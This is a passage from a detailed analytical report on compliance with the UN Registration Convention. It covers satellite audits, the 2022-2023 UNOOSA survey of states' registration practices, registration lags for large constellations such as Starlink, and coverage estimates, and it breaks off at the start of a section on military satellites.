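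McDowell has had to decide which state to assign a satellite to when its owner's state has disclaimed it. *Complications* assigns those disclaimed by Britain and the Netherlands to the states that launched them, which adds several to France's total. He invited readers to suggest a better solution. Such choices can change a country's ranking without affecting total coverage.

The audit is also probably wrong about at least one object. Jakhu and colleagues write that the United States omitted Zarya, the first module of the International Space Station, from its filings, but *Complications* lists Zarya as registered in the same UN document as the station's Quest, Harmony and Tranquility modules.

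### Late reports and missing orbits

Jakhu and colleagues found that states usually register a satellite within one to two years of launch, if they register it at all. Perek had found that most reports in earlier decades arrived within several months. The two studies may have measured the delay slightly differently, but nothing suggests that reporting had become faster.

About 140 satellites were registered ten years or more after launch. Many of these entries date from around 2003 onwards, when the UN and its members tried to fill old gaps. These late entries improved coverage but made the record of delays look worse.

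Part of the delay arose inside the UN. Russia submitted its data for April 2014 in July, and the UN published them in November. The UN took about a year to publish two Russian documents covering May to July 2014, even though some of their contents were already in UNOOSA's online database. Russia was far slower at other times, and sent data for some missing months of 2011 only in August 2014.

Jakhu and colleagues argue that, with the internet, "as soon as practicable" should now mean hours or days. That seems too strict for shared launches. Philippe Achilleas, a French space lawyer, told the 2014 symposium that individual satellites in a swarm can be hard to identify, and a government cannot report an orbit until it knows which object is its own. A limit of weeks would be easier to defend, though most states would still have missed it.

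Many entries were also incomplete. Of the 6,586 registered satellites that the audit checked, 545, or 8 per cent, lacked the required orbital figures. Of these, 156 were on escape or deep-space paths, for which Earth-orbit figures make little sense. Another 81 were geostationary satellites of countries other than the United States and Russia. Those countries often gave only a longitude, which is enough to locate a satellite roughly because geostationary orbits are so alike.

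That leaves 308 entries with no such excuse: 237 American, 45 Russian or Soviet, and 26 from other countries. Some of the American ones were short-lived payloads that re-entered before the reporting period ended. The Convention makes no exception for these, and a government can still know the orbit of a payload that flies only briefly.

The figures that states did give mostly agreed very well with published tracking data, but some mistakes were large. Some American entries appear to list distances in nautical miles as kilometres, which understates them by almost half. In at least one other entry, someone forgot to subtract the Earth's radius, which would put the satellite more than 6,000 kilometres too high. Both mistakes concern military satellites, and Jakhu and colleagues blame careless copying from a classified source.

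### Proposals for verification

Jakhu and colleagues made two sets of proposals. One consists of changes to registration practice, most of which they linked to particular categories of missing payloads. Adding up those categories gives the largest number of gaps that each change could have closed:

| Proposed change | Missing payloads |
|---|---|
| Simplify the process for new or occasional space states | 55 |
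| Require entries for satellites launched before a state joined the Convention, or already re-entered | 54 |
| Require entries for all objects except fragments, whether they work or not | 51 |
| Clarify who registers after a joint launch, perhaps by giving the launch operator the main responsibility | 51 |
| Alert states to omissions, perhaps with help from outside experts | 40 |
| Set expectations for timely reports | 36 |

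Together these changes would cover 287 of the 323 classified payloads. The other 36 include all 17 omissions that were probably deliberate. Not all of the 287 would be registered, since some governments would ignore the new rules as they had the old ones. Changes that impose new duties would probably need an amendment, which would bind only the states that accepted it. Alerts are the cheapest option and need no new law. UNOOSA already marks the gaps in its index, and several states filled theirs soon after McDowell first published his list.

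The other proposal is an international system to check what states report. The researchers suggest that countries pool data from civilian satellites, an arrangement they call Multilateral Technical Means, and share the results through an International Data Centre. Imaging satellites in low orbit would look for preparations at launch sites. Weather satellites in geostationary orbit would look for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, which is strongest at wavelengths between about 2 and 5 micrometres.

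Timing is the main technical difficulty. A polar-orbiting weather satellite passes over the same place only twice a day, and a geostationary one takes an image about every 15 minutes. The researchers think that detecting a launch would require an image every few minutes, so several countries would have to coordinate their satellites. American and Russian early-warning satellites can already detect launches, but their data are secret. Jakhu and colleagues say that using weather satellites is worth examining, but they do not report testing it.

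Even a working system would address only a small part of the problem. The researchers had already identified all the missing payloads from existing sources, mostly public ones. In nearly every case the satellite was known, but no government had written to register it. An exhaust plume shows that a rocket has launched, but not whether it carried one satellite or dozens of cubesats, what they are for, or which state should register them.

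China's weather satellite FY-1C, one of their own examples, illustrates this limit. China registered the satellite in 1999 and destroyed it in a weapons test in January 2007, but never told the UN that it was no longer in orbit. Tracking stations had followed the event, so more sensors would have added little to what other governments knew. Those governments had no procedure for making China update its entry.

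Jakhu and colleagues justify the system partly by claiming that parties, "by and large, do not comply" with the Convention. Elsewhere in the paper they call the Convention "moderately successful" and say deliberate abuses are few, which fits their figures better. Their stronger argument is that a neutral body could name states that fail to register. At present, outside checks rely heavily on the American catalogue, and the United States can omit its own secret satellites from it. A shared catalogue would reduce this dependence, especially if it included tracking data from several countries. In 2016 Di Pippo mentioned the related idea of combining the register with a neutral service that would warn operators of risks in orbit.

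Independent researchers have since made part of such a catalogue available. *The General Catalog of Space Objects (GCAT)* (McDowell, 2020) lists known artificial objects in space, past and present. Anyone may reuse it, and McDowell updates it about once a month. It provides the list of launches for a new audit, but the researcher still has to compare it with the UN filings. McDowell used to maintain his own edition of those filings but, according to *The United Nations Registry of Space Objects*, stopped updating it because UNOOSA's online index was good enough. With the index offline in 2026, anyone repeating the audit would have to search the UN documents one by one or find an older copy of the data.

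## 2022 to 2023: what states told the UN about late and missing registrations

Jakhu and his colleagues had to infer from launch records why satellites were missing from the register. In December 2022 UNOOSA started a project, funded by the United Kingdom, in which it asked governments for the reasons. The UN Information Service in Vienna announced the project and reported that 85 per cent of nearly 14,000 satellites had been registered.

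UNOOSA sent a questionnaire to the permanent missions in Vienna and invited every UN member to take part. Forty-six states and ESA answered in writing, gave interviews or did both. UNOOSA interviewed more than 75 officials and experts from space agencies, aviation authorities and a wide range of ministries. It asked about national law, registries, licensing, joint launches, and what each state tells the UN and when. It also drew on its own records and on a two-day meeting of registration officials in May 2023. UNOOSA published the study that November without identifying which government gave which answer.

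### Who answered

Thirty-six of the 46 states were parties to the Registration Convention, just under half of the 75 parties at the time. They included the United States, India, Japan and France. China and Russia, two of the largest launching countries, are not on the list of participants, although both had given UNOOSA a contact for registration matters. The study doesn't explain their absence, and its findings on delays don't cover them.

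Few of the states with the worst records took part, either. Of the 47 participants, 38 had registered at least one object, and five of the other nine had never launched anything. Only the remaining four, Armenia, Estonia, Portugal and Rwanda, might have explained why a state with something in orbit had never registered an object. Vietnam, Singapore, Switzerland and Iran, which the 2018 audit listed among the states that had registered nothing, did not take part.

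Most findings refer only to "some", "several" or "a few" participants, and a state with one cubesat counts as much as a state with thousands of satellites, so readers cannot work out from the replies how many satellites are missing for each reason. Officials were also describing their own compliance to UNOOSA, the office that receives their filings. They were anonymous to readers but not to UNOOSA, which went through each participant's registration status with them. This review probably kept the answers closer to the facts, though outsiders cannot check them.

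The survey is much better evidence of what officials believe the law requires and how their offices work, which launch records cannot show.

### Six reasons for not registering

Some officials said they had no duty to register a satellite because their state was not a party to the Convention. They were correct, but a non-party can still report voluntarily under resolution 1721 B, as Kenya, Malaysia, Monaco, the Philippines and Thailand had done in their latest filings. If a party launches a non-party's satellite from its territory, that party is a launching State, and Article II requires it to register the satellite if no other party does. Officials from parties in this situation said they urged the non-party to file voluntarily. Some non-parties refused, on the grounds that nothing obliged them to.

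Others thought they had no duty to register a satellite because students had built it, or because it was only a demonstration. The Convention has no exception for either case. National licensing rules may have encouraged the mistake. Some governments exempt cubesats or university satellites from insurance, and several have simpler procedures for academic missions, so an official could easily assume that registration was optional too.

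The third claim was that a satellite that had already re-entered no longer needed registering. The duty arises at launch, and nothing in the Convention cancels it when the satellite comes down. The phrase "as soon as practicable" might excuse a state that had not yet reported a satellite which lasted only a week, but it does not excuse never reporting it. Registration can still be useful after re-entry if surviving pieces hit the ground and someone needs to know which government to ask about them.

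Officials whose states did register satellites gave different explanations for the ones they had left out. Some had expected another state to register the satellite. The launching States have to choose which of them will register it, however, and they have not done so if each is waiting for another. A few participants saw no need to consult because the owner's state normally registers. That is a reasonable working rule, but it fails when the owner's state does not know about the satellite.

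A better legal argument is that the state was not a launching State and so could not be the State of registry. Applying this argument to the facts is difficult, because a government that reads "procures" narrowly can exclude itself from launches that its own companies paid for, as critics accused the Netherlands of doing. States that took this position reported their satellites under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty instead. The use of Article XI for this purpose is still unsettled, and the International Institute of Space Law (IISL, 2026) prepared an analysis of the article's gaps and ambiguities for the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS.

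Finally, some officials were still waiting for the operator to send the data. This explains a late report, and the Convention allows some delay. But the Convention puts the duty to report on the state, and Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires the state to supervise its operators continuously. A government can make prompt reporting a condition of a company's licence. Officials said that operators mostly understood the ITU's frequency procedures but knew less about registration and did not always treat it as urgent. One registration office could ask operators to clarify what they sent but had no power to inspect or verify it.

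Only non-membership and not being a launching State could free a government from the duty to register. Neither frees the other launching States, so a satellite can be missing from the register for a reason that is valid for the government that gives it.

### Where the time goes

Participants interpreted "as soon as practicable" to mean anything from days to years. Much of the delay comes from administrative choices about how long operators have to report and how often governments write to the UN.

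Some governments gave operators between 14 days and three months after launch to supply the information, and at least one set a limit of two days. The governments then filed case by case, monthly, quarterly, twice a year or once a year. Combining the ends of these ranges gives an idea of the effect:

| | Quick schedule | Slow schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's deadline after launch | 14 days | 3 months |
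| Longest wait for the next filing | 1 month | 12 months |
| Longest registration lag | about 6 weeks | 15 months |

The slow schedule assumes that the operator's data arrive just after the office has sent its yearly letter. If launches were spread evenly over the year, an average satellite would still wait about six months for the next letter. The 2018 audit found that states usually registered within one to two years. An office on the slow schedule could take close to that long even if everyone met their deadlines and no forms were lost. Filing four times a year instead of once would cut its longest lag from fifteen months to six.

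One state does most of the registration work before launch. It enters a satellite in its national registry when it authorises the mission. After launch, the operator sends an update with the actual orbit, and the state files with the UN about two weeks later. Another state starts talking to the operator early enough that only the orbital data are outstanding after launch. An entry made before launch has to be removed if the rocket fails, but that seems a minor drawback. Almost everything Article IV requires, apart from the orbit and the exact launch date, is known when a government issues a licence.

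Some delays are harder to avoid. A cubesat may wait aboard the International Space Station before being released, and some governments do not register it until after its release. Others wait for the satellite's international designator, which in practice comes from the US Space Force.

After a state submits a registration, there is a further wait before it is published. This wait does not count towards registration lag, but anyone searching the register cannot tell the two delays apart. On 28 July 2025 UNOOSA had 20 submissions in process, including four from the United States and three from Russia. One of the 20, from Italy, was still in process on 23 February 2026, almost seven months later.

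### Satellites that have come down

Fewer than a third of the participating parties, a dozen at most, told UNOOSA that they sent the re-entry notices that Article IV requires.

The figure includes states that said they would send a notice, so the number that had already sent one may be lower. Some of the rest said that none of their satellites had re-entered yet, so they had broken no rule. UNOOSA does not give the size of either group. Some other governments were still working out a procedure, in some cases decades after the duty took effect. A few non-parties, which have no such duty, said they sent notices or would do so.

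More than half of the participants said they kept track of whether their satellites were still working, and officials said operators had to report changes of status. So in many countries the information probably reaches a government office but not the UN. States without their own tracking equipment said they found it hard to keep up with satellites after launch. This is a weak excuse for not reporting re-entries, because the American tracking catalogue is public, but tracking data may not reveal that a satellite has stopped working.

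Failure to report a re-entry does not affect coverage, since a satellite that burned up years ago still counts as registered. But anyone relying only on the UN register would think that many burned-up satellites were still in orbit. A government can also avoid the duty to report a re-entry by never registering the satellite, because under Article IV the duty covers only objects that the state has already reported.

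### Settling the State of registry before launch

A registration office has little leverage after launch, when the operator is busy and the foreign partner may not answer. Most of the practical remedies that officials described therefore apply before launch, and the strongest is the licence.

Nearly two-thirds of participants had national space laws. Several said they identify the State of registry when they assess an application, and will not authorise a launch until the states involved have agreed on one. Another state requires its companies and universities to get a permit wherever the launch takes place. This addresses a common cause of missing entries, which is that a satellite launches on a foreign rocket without its own government knowing. One regulator offers a free traffic-light assessment before anyone applies, so that it hears about a project while the plans can still change.

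An official whose country had introduced licensing thought companies needed little pressure. "The private sector wants the prestige and publicity of having their satellites registered," the official told UNOOSA. This may be true of companies looking for investors, but other officials complained that operators are slow to send data.

Licensing also has gaps. Some states exempt defence and other government satellites, so the office that checks for registration may never see a ministry's own satellite. States without a space law have no licence to which they could attach a registration condition. And a condition that an operator has met by launch day gives the operator little reason to report a re-entry ten years later.

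Launch companies can impose the same condition by contract. Some refuse to launch a satellite until the customer has named a State of registry, partly because they worry about liability. In one shared launch of several cubesats, the government that had agreed to register a satellite gave the launch company a written commitment to do so. This could work even where the customer's country has no space law, since a university that wants its satellite launched has to find the right ministry. But officials said only that launch companies sometimes ask for a State of registry. A company that does not ask may attract customers who would rather not wait for their governments.

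Governments with spaceports can make standing agreements with the countries that launch from them. These agreements, which officials called "blanket" arrangements, settle in advance which state will register the satellites in a series of launches, and the two sides review them from time to time. Countries that launch together often have such agreements or at least know whom to contact. One state required an exchange of letters between foreign ministries before it would agree to register a satellite, which gives certainty but takes a lot of diplomatic work when the satellite weighs only one kilogram.

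### Registration of last resort

States with launch sites told UNOOSA that in extreme cases, when no other government would register a satellite after launch, they had reluctantly registered it themselves to avoid leaving an "orphan satellite". They called this "a registration of last resort".

Their reluctance is understandable, because registration gives the launching country jurisdiction and control over a satellite that a foreign team operates from abroad. One official said their country would generally want the state where the satellite is operated to register it. Registering adds nothing to the liability the launching country already has, so the usual worry about liability is misplaced here. The country mainly takes on the job of keeping the entry up to date, without any authority over the people who have the information.

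These states did only what Article II requires of a launching State when no other launching State registers the object. If every state with a spaceport did the same, few satellites would go unregistered because no government was willing to register them. The study gives no number of such cases, but officials called them extreme, which suggests that there are few. Several states planning spaceports intended to follow the existing practice of not registering foreign payloads.

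### Supplementary registries

A *supplementary registry* is a national list of satellites in which a state has some interest but for which it is not the State of registry. Most participants had never heard of the idea. A few kept such lists, and others were considering them. These participants saw the lists as a way to record foreign satellites launched from their territory, satellites whose operators they supervise without regarding themselves as a launching State, and satellites that have changed hands in orbit.

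These lists help a government keep track of what it has licensed or launched. If the government publishes them, other countries can also see where to direct questions. But the lists do not fulfil the duty in Article II. A satellite could appear on the launching country's supplementary list as a foreign payload and on the operator's country's list as another country's launch, while neither country registers it with the UN. The lists are most useful when a third state has already registered the satellite, or when officials compare them and notice that nobody has.

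### Finding the right official

Even governments that want to agree on a State of registry may not know whom to ask. Officials said that "finding the correct person" was hardest when the other government knew little about the mission or had not joined the space treaties. In 2007, resolution 62/101 recommended that states appoint contact points for registration and that UNOOSA publish their details. The 2023 study lists 55 states that had appointed contact points, and UNOOSA credits its project with about 50 new or updated contacts.

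By November 2025, UNOOSA's public list of contact points covered 72 states and one organisation, Intersputnik. It included the United States and France, which were both missing from the 2023 list. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because Jordan was not among the 55 on the 2023 list even though its entry dates from 2021. India, which launches satellites for other countries, was on neither list.

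Thirty-four states had sent new details during 2025, but some entries were four years old. Nine states, including Japan and Spain, ask enquirers to go through UNOOSA. Eight list only officials' private email accounts, which will be of little use once those officials change jobs. Australia's entry should stay useful for longer because it gives the name and address of an office.

### The project after 2023

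The second and last phase of the project ran from February to September 2025. The contact points met again in Vienna on 12 and 13 May, at UNOOSA's *Second Meeting of National Focal Points on Registration* (2025), and an online workshop with the ITU followed in June. *Critical registrations along the satellite lifecycle* (Glaude, Marchetti and O'Donnell, 2025) describes the sequence taught at the workshop, in which a team decides where to register its satellite while still planning the project. The final product was the toolkit of good practices. According to UNOOSA's presentation in September 2025, it recommends that governments coordinate before launch, keep a contact at each operator and report re-entries. The toolkit is advisory, and much of it repeats resolution 62/101.

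There are some signs of progress. UNOOSA received registrations for old satellites during the first phase but does not say how many. Portugal, which had registered nothing when the study came out, had a submission in process by July 2025. UNOOSA (2026) reported that states registered a record 2,636 objects in 2025.

None of this establishes that the project improved compliance. A record number of registrations is to be expected when launches are also growing fast. The reported rise in coverage during the first phase is not reliable evidence either, because the two percentages must rest on different counts or different dates. The figure announced in December 2022 was 85 per cent of 14,000, or 11,900. The study's foreword, eleven months later, put coverage at about 91.5 per cent, with 15,550 satellites registered out of almost 17,000. That would require some 3,650 new registrations in less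 than a year, but the same foreword gives only 2,250 for 2023 up to that point.

The foreword's totals are easier to compare with those UNOOSA presented in September 2025, when states had registered about 19,928 of 21,750 functional objects. Over those two years, states registered roughly 4,400 more objects, while the number launched rose by about 4,750. The share registered therefore hardly changed on this measure. The second phase did not include another survey, so the 2023 replies on filing schedules and re-entry notices are the most recent.

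## 2019 to 2026: registering constellations of thousands of satellites

The world launched 221 payloads in 2016 and about twenty times as many in 2025. *Satellite statistics*, McDowell's running count on Jonathan's Space Pages, puts the 2025 total at 4,526, of which 3,720 were American. The consultancy BryceTech counted 4,544. Via Satellite (2026) reported this as 54 per cent more than in 2024, which implies a total of about 2,950 that year. Partway through 2026, McDowell had counted another 3,244.

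Most of the growth comes from constellations that provide internet access from low orbit, above all Starlink. SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in large batches in 2019. SpaceX rockets carried 85 per cent of all spacecraft launched in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*. Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population "rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000"* describes a 2026 survey in which Starlink had 11,041 of the world's 16,819 working satellites.

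Registrations have grown much more slowly than launches. UNOOSA received over 2,050 in 2022, and 2,250 in 2023 by the time it published its survey that November. In 2025 it received a record 2,636, about 1,900 fewer than the number of objects launched that year.

### How the United States, Britain and China file

The UN Secretariat found in *Registration of large constellations and megaconstellations* (2022) that, by the end of 2021, states had registered 94 per cent of the roughly 2,350 satellites in constellations of more than 1,000. Nearly all of the 2,350 belonged to Starlink, with 1,944 satellites, or the British company OneWeb, with 394. For constellations of 100 to 1,000 satellites, the share was 93 per cent, excluding about 100 "sprites", tiny craft that a cubesat released in 2019 and that were too small to track. Including them would lower the share to about 84 per cent.

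These constellations are easier to register than the same number of unrelated satellites because a government deals with one licensed operator, whose satellites are nearly identical and are launched 30 to 60 at a time. The Secretariat found gaps where governments had no working procedure or had not settled who was responsible. Some governments registered their ordinary satellites but left out those in large constellations. Sometimes several states took part in one constellation and inadvertently failed to choose a State of registry. Belgium avoided this problem with the scientific project QB50 by registering satellites operated by universities in other countries.

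The United States and Britain responded to the larger numbers of satellites by filing more often and switching to spreadsheets. UNOOSA's *Resources and Reference Material for States & Organizations* now recommends the Excel version of its model form for anyone registering several objects.

On 29 September 2025, for example, the Permanent Mission of the United States sent a filing to register launches from May and June. The published document runs to 34 pages, with a separate row for every satellite of Starlink and of Kuiper, Amazon's rival constellation. Each row gives the satellite's international designator, name, launch date, launch site and the four orbital figures, but only a letter for its function. Starlink and Kuiper satellites are marked "C", which covers "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications". The form has no column for the owner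 or operator, although a name such as Starlink-33932 makes the operator easy to guess.

Registration came 93 days after the last launches in June and 150 days after the first in May. Telling apart satellites launched together accounts for some of this delay, but the Secretariat put that part at days or weeks, so it is unlikely to explain three months or more. The filing gives orbits as of 31 May and 30 June, so they were already three to four months old when the letter was sent.

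The United States also states in its covering note that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for every object it registers, and that it files "in the spirit of contributing to the practical effectiveness of the treaties". The reservation hardly matters for a Starlink satellite launched from Florida. It could matter for Hawk-12A, which is in the same filing but was launched from New Zealand, because an entry from a state that was not a launching State would have no clear basis in the Convention. But the American approach at least gives the satellite an entry and a government to ask about it, unlike the Dutch refusal to register NSS-6 and NSS-7.

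Britain has launched none of OneWeb's satellites from its own territory, so it must be registering them as the state that procured the launches. It also publishes its national registry and a supplementary one online, according to the UK Space Agency's *UK Registry of Space Objects* (2021). The Secretariat noted in 2022 that filings for the two big constellations included additional details such as the operator's website, the date on which a satellite would reach its intended orbit, and the date of re-entry. The 2025 American filing gives only the re-entry date, so the other two details probably came from Britain, unless the United States has since stopped including them.

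China's two large constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, are newer, and both began launching in the second half of 2024. A state-owned company runs Guowang, and Shanghai's city government backs Qianfan. China has usually registered satellites in large groups and listed the owner only as "China". If it continues to list the owner this way, the owner's name will not show which constellation a satellite belongs to. UNOOSA was already processing one Chinese submission, number 1237, in July 2025 and was still processing it in February 2026. Until the UN publishes it, outsiders cannot tell which satellites it covers.

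### One entry for each satellite, or one for each batch

When UNOOSA asked governments about constellations in 2023, their main question was whether to register satellites individually or in batches. Batch registration can mean sending one letter with a row for each satellite, as the United States does, and nothing in the Convention prevents that. It can also mean making a single entry for everything launched on one rocket, which is much harder to reconcile with the Convention. Article IV requires five items of information "concerning each space object", and one set of orbital figures for 28 satellites does not describe each of them unless they all share the same orbit.

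Satellites launched together sometimes have nearly identical registration entries. On 10 May 2025 SpaceX launched 26 Starlink satellites from California. At the end of the month they all had an inclination of 70 degrees and a period of 93.34 minutes, and their highest and lowest points agreed to within a kilometre. The American filing lists them in 26 rows that differ in almost nothing but the satellites' names and designators.

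The 28 satellites launched from Florida on 13 May are a better argument for separate rows. By 31 May, 19 of them had reached about 480 kilometres, while the other nine were between 423 and 445 kilometres and apparently still climbing. One set of figures would have been wrong for about a third of the batch or more. Satellites launched together also fail, re-enter and change hands separately, so a government would have to break up a joint entry as soon as one of them did. A joint entry would shorten the document, but an operator can generate 28 spreadsheet rows about as easily as one.

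The chairman of the Legal Subcommittee's working group on the space treaties looked for a middle option in the United Nations' *Discussion paper by the Chair of the Working Group* (2022). According to Chernykh (2023), in *Some Considerations on How to Improve the UN Register*, he suggested that the first satellite of a constellation have a full registration and that later entries refer back to it for any details they shared. States would do this in Part D of the model form, which is for voluntary additions. This would reduce repetition without changing the registration system, though each satellite would still need its own designator and orbit.

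In March 2023 the working group agreed on a set of recommendations, which appear in the subcommittee's report, United Nations (2023). States filing information on "a space object forming part of a satellite constellation" should give further consideration to following resolution 62/101. They could also consider supplying:

- the owner and operator, with contact details where practicable
- links to official information, such as the national registry
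- contact details for the officials who run that registry

The singular "a space object" suggests that the group had individual entries in mind, and the recommendations don't endorse a joint entry for a whole launch. They also don't set a deadline. One delegation said that registration information should be timely, reliable and accurate, but the group recorded this as a view, not a recommendation.

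Under the most practical of the recommendations, a state that has reported to the UN could post the information on a public website linked to its national registry while it waits for the UN to publish the report, as Britain already did. For the American filing, this would have given readers the data 85 days sooner.

The working group has left for later the related question of whether the treaties allow a launching country to register satellites "on behalf" of a customer's state, if that state has agreed beforehand. This would suit a country that launches many foreign satellites.

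Chernykh, a lawyer at RUDN University in Moscow, proposes a smaller change. She would add a "constellation" column and a filter to UNOOSA's online index, which listed Starlink satellites one by one with nothing to connect them. However, the United Nations Secretariat noted that governments often do not mention that a satellite belongs to a large constellation, so UNOOSA has to work it out from unofficial sources.

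### Orbits that are out of date on arrival

The Convention's drafters had in mind satellites that mostly stayed where the rocket put them. A Starlink satellite starts in a low orbit, climbs under its own power, adjusts its orbit throughout its working life and finally burns up in the atmosphere. A single set of orbital parameters can describe its orbit at only one moment.

On 31 May, Starlink-34138, launched on 13 May, had a period of 93.47 minutes at a height of about 444 kilometres. Most of the satellites launched with it were already at about 483 kilometres, with a period of 94.27 minutes. The UN published these figures almost seven months later. If Starlink-34138 had joined the others by then, a prediction that started from its exact position but used the registered period would make each orbit 0.8 minutes too short. At more than 15 orbits a day, the prediction would be about 12 minutes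 wrong after one day, or well over 5,000 kilometres at the satellite's speed of nearly 8 kilometres per second.

Satellites in these constellations also don't last long. The American filing lists 55 objects that came down in June 2025, and 49 of them had gone up in 2020 or later. Worldwide, according to the survey in Unmanned Airspace, the number of working satellites rose by about 3,800, or 29 per cent, in a year, while operators launched 4,737. So roughly 900 to 1,000 must have stopped working or re-entered in that time.

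The United States reports these re-entries with its new launches, which is more than most parties do. Its entries therefore show when a Starlink satellite was launched and when it re-entered, but the orbit on the register is wrong for most of the time in between.

### Coverage since 2023

UNOOSA's figures for coverage go up and down in a way that needs some explanation.

| Date | Coverage | Registered | Launched |
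|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 91.5% | 15,550 | almost 17,000 |
| June 2024 | 89% | about 16,500 | about 18,500 |
| July 2024 | 88% | not stated | not stated |
| July 2025 | 88% | not stated | not stated |
| September 2025 | 91.6% | about 19,928 | 21,750 |
| February 2026 | 85% | not stated | not stated |

The June 2024 row comes from the contents of the online index. The rows without totals come from UNOOSA's website, including the July 2024 version of its register page (UNOOSA, 2024). The table leaves out the December 2022 figure, which does not fit the later totals.

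The fall in the registration rate from 91.5 per cent to 88 per cent by July 2024 looks real. Between November 2023 and June 2024, states registered about 950 more objects while about 1,500 were launched, so the number of unregistered objects rose from roughly 1,450 to 2,000.

UNOOSA's figures for September 2025 are out of line with those for other dates, probably because its launch total of 21,750 was several months out of date. By McDowell's count, the world had launched about 20,460 payloads by the end of 2024. UNOOSA's total would leave only about 1,300 for the first eight or nine months of 2025, a year in which 4,526 went up. UNOOSA may instead count fewer kinds of object than McDowell does, but this is less likely. Adding three-quarters of 2025's launches to McDowell's figure gives about 23,900 payloads and coverage of about 83 per cent.

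On that reading, coverage had been falling since 2023, rather than recovering in 2025 and then collapsing over the winter, and 85 per cent in February 2026 is about what one would expect from the launch figures. If states had kept registering objects at the average rate of the previous two years, about 200 a month, they would have registered roughly 21,000 by then, or 84 per cent of McDowell's total of 24,989 for the end of 2025.

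### How a delay turns into missing satellites

As with the launches of 2015 to 2017, much of the gap may consist of satellites whose registrations are merely late. The share missing at any moment depends on the launch rate and the lag:

share missing = (*L* × *T* + *M*) / *N*

Here *L* is the number of launches per year, *T* the average lag in years, *M* the number of older satellites that no state will register, and *N* the total launched since 1957.

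Delays alone can keep coverage below 100 per cent, even if every satellite is eventually registered. In a hypothetical case where 3,000 satellites are launched each year and registration takes an average of one year, 3,000 are awaiting registration at any time. If 20,000 have been launched in total, coverage is 85 per cent.

The actual figures for the end of 2025 are close to this. With 85 per cent of McDowell's 24,989 payloads registered, about 3,750 are unregistered. The 2018 audit's updated table listed 469 unregistered satellites from launches up to 2016. Some of these have probably been registered since, so 400 is a reasonable guess for the permanent gaps. The other 3,350 equal about nine months of launches at the 2025 rate, so an average registration lag of nine months would be enough to explain them all.

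If the American filing is typical, its average lag of about four months would keep some 1,240 American satellites off the register at any time, or 5 per cent of the world total. Other countries launched only about 800 payloads in 2025, so they would need an average lag of more than two and a half years to account for the other 2,000-plus satellites in the backlog.

A likelier explanation is that UNOOSA's percentage includes only filings that the UN has published. If so, the wait for an American satellite would average nearly seven months, and the American backlog would rise to about 2,100. The remaining 1,250 or so would be about eighteen months of other countries' launches, which fits the one to two years that the 2018 audit found to be usual. But UNOOSA does not say when it counts an object as registered, and later American filings may have been slower than this one.

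Under the formula, the percentage of objects registered can change even if governments register them no faster or slower, so a rise or fall next year should be interpreted cautiously. If launches stayed at 4,526 a year and the average lag at nine months, the backlog would stay the same size while the total kept growing, and only about 8 per cent would be missing by the end of 2030. Cutting the lag would raise coverage much sooner. An average lag of three months would have put coverage at about 94 per cent at the end of 2025.

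### UNOOSA's workload and the missing portal

In February 2026, UNOOSA listed 24 submissions as in process. Five of them, one each from China, Germany, Italy, Japan and Pakistan, had already been on the list in July 2025. UNOOSA does not say whether it was waiting for answers from those governments, for translations or for its own staff.

Satellites in a submission on the list may already be in the register. UNOOSA entered the American data for May and June 2025 on 3 October, four days after the date of the letter. The UN document is dated 23 December, and the submission was still on the list on 23 February. Publication took longer than registration because the UN issues even a spreadsheet of names and numbers as a document in six languages.

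The online index used to show entries that UNOOSA had made but the UN had not yet published. It was offline in February 2026, so outsiders had no convenient way to see them.

An online registration portal was supposed to deal with much of this. In the foreword to the 2023 study, Holla-Maini wrote of making the register digital and "fit for purpose" in 2024. The working group had welcomed the portal that March and asked UNOOSA to consider how it could process constellation filings efficiently, but "within existing resources", meaning without extra money. The British-funded registration project ended in September 2025.

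The portal was due in 2024 but does not seem to have opened. In 2025 UNOOSA was still asking governments to fill in a form in Excel, Word or PDF and send it through their permanent missions. In February 2026 its register page still offered no portal.

A working portal could check each row for missing or impossible figures and publish it the same day. Readers could then have seen the American filing about twelve weeks sooner. The three to five months before the United States sent the letter would have remained, because only the US government could shorten that delay.

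### Could the register help to prevent collisions?

With nearly 17,000 working satellites in orbit, some governments and lawyers would like the UN to help operators avoid collisions between their satellites, as part of what they call space traffic management. During the Legal Subcommittee's debate in 2023, one delegation wanted states to keep considering a 2016 proposal for a UN platform to collect and share information on objects and events in space. Chernykh suggests UNOOSA could upgrade the register by borrowing from Space-Track, the American website, which also helps operators exchange information.

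Masson-Zwaan and colleagues object that the information in national registries and the UN register is not detailed enough for such a system. Two incidents that Chernykh cites as examples of the danger support their objection. In September 2019 ESA moved one of its satellites out of the way of Starlink 44, which SpaceX was lowering to test its propulsion. In 2021 China moved its space station twice to avoid Starlink satellites. Chernykh reasonably blames a lack of information, but no entry under Article IV would have supplied it. ESA and China needed to know where the Starlink satellites were that day, where SpaceX meant to send them next, and whom to call.

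To keep satellite positions current, the register would need far more frequent updates as well as more columns. One updated position a day for each working satellite would come to about six million entries a year, whereas states registered 2,636 objects in 2025. Space-Track already publishes orbits in bulk. To do the same, UNOOSA would need its own sensors or a steady supply of data from states.

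Operators planning a new constellation would also want to know about other constellations before they are launched. The International Astronautical Federation (IAF), describing a 2023 conference session on registering constellations, noted that the ITU collects this information and the UN register does not. But frequency filings are a poor guide to what will be launched. By early 2022, operators had announced constellations of as many as 300,000 satellites.

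Governments are far from agreeing on a traffic system. In the 2023 debate, one delegation wanted a full treaty, another wanted guidelines and standards but no binding rules for now, and a third wanted states to agree first on what "space traffic management" means. There was also a warning against excessive restrictions on countries with less technical capacity. Any of these delegations could block consensus in COPUOS.

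A more realistic use for the register would be as a directory of operators' contact details, which go out of date much more slowly than orbital data. In its January 2022 reply to China's complaint, the United States wanted the two countries to deal with such risks directly and asked for current contact details for the organisations that operate crewed spacecraft. The working group's 2023 recommendations already invite states to supply operators' contact details for satellites in constellations. The United States launches most of those satellites, but its September 2025 filing does not include these details.

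## Military satellites, from vague descriptions to Russia's refusal in 2026

The Registration Convention has no military exception, so a state must give the UN the same five items of information for a spy satellite as for a weather satellite. For about sixty years, governments nearly always registered their military satellites but said very little about them.

The Soviet Union numbered most of its satellites in one series called Cosmos, which mixed scientific, civilian and military missions. Its standard description for them was "investigation of the upper atmosphere and outer space". Nobody could tell from such an entry whether a satellite measured radiation or tracked warships by radar, as Cosmos 954 did.

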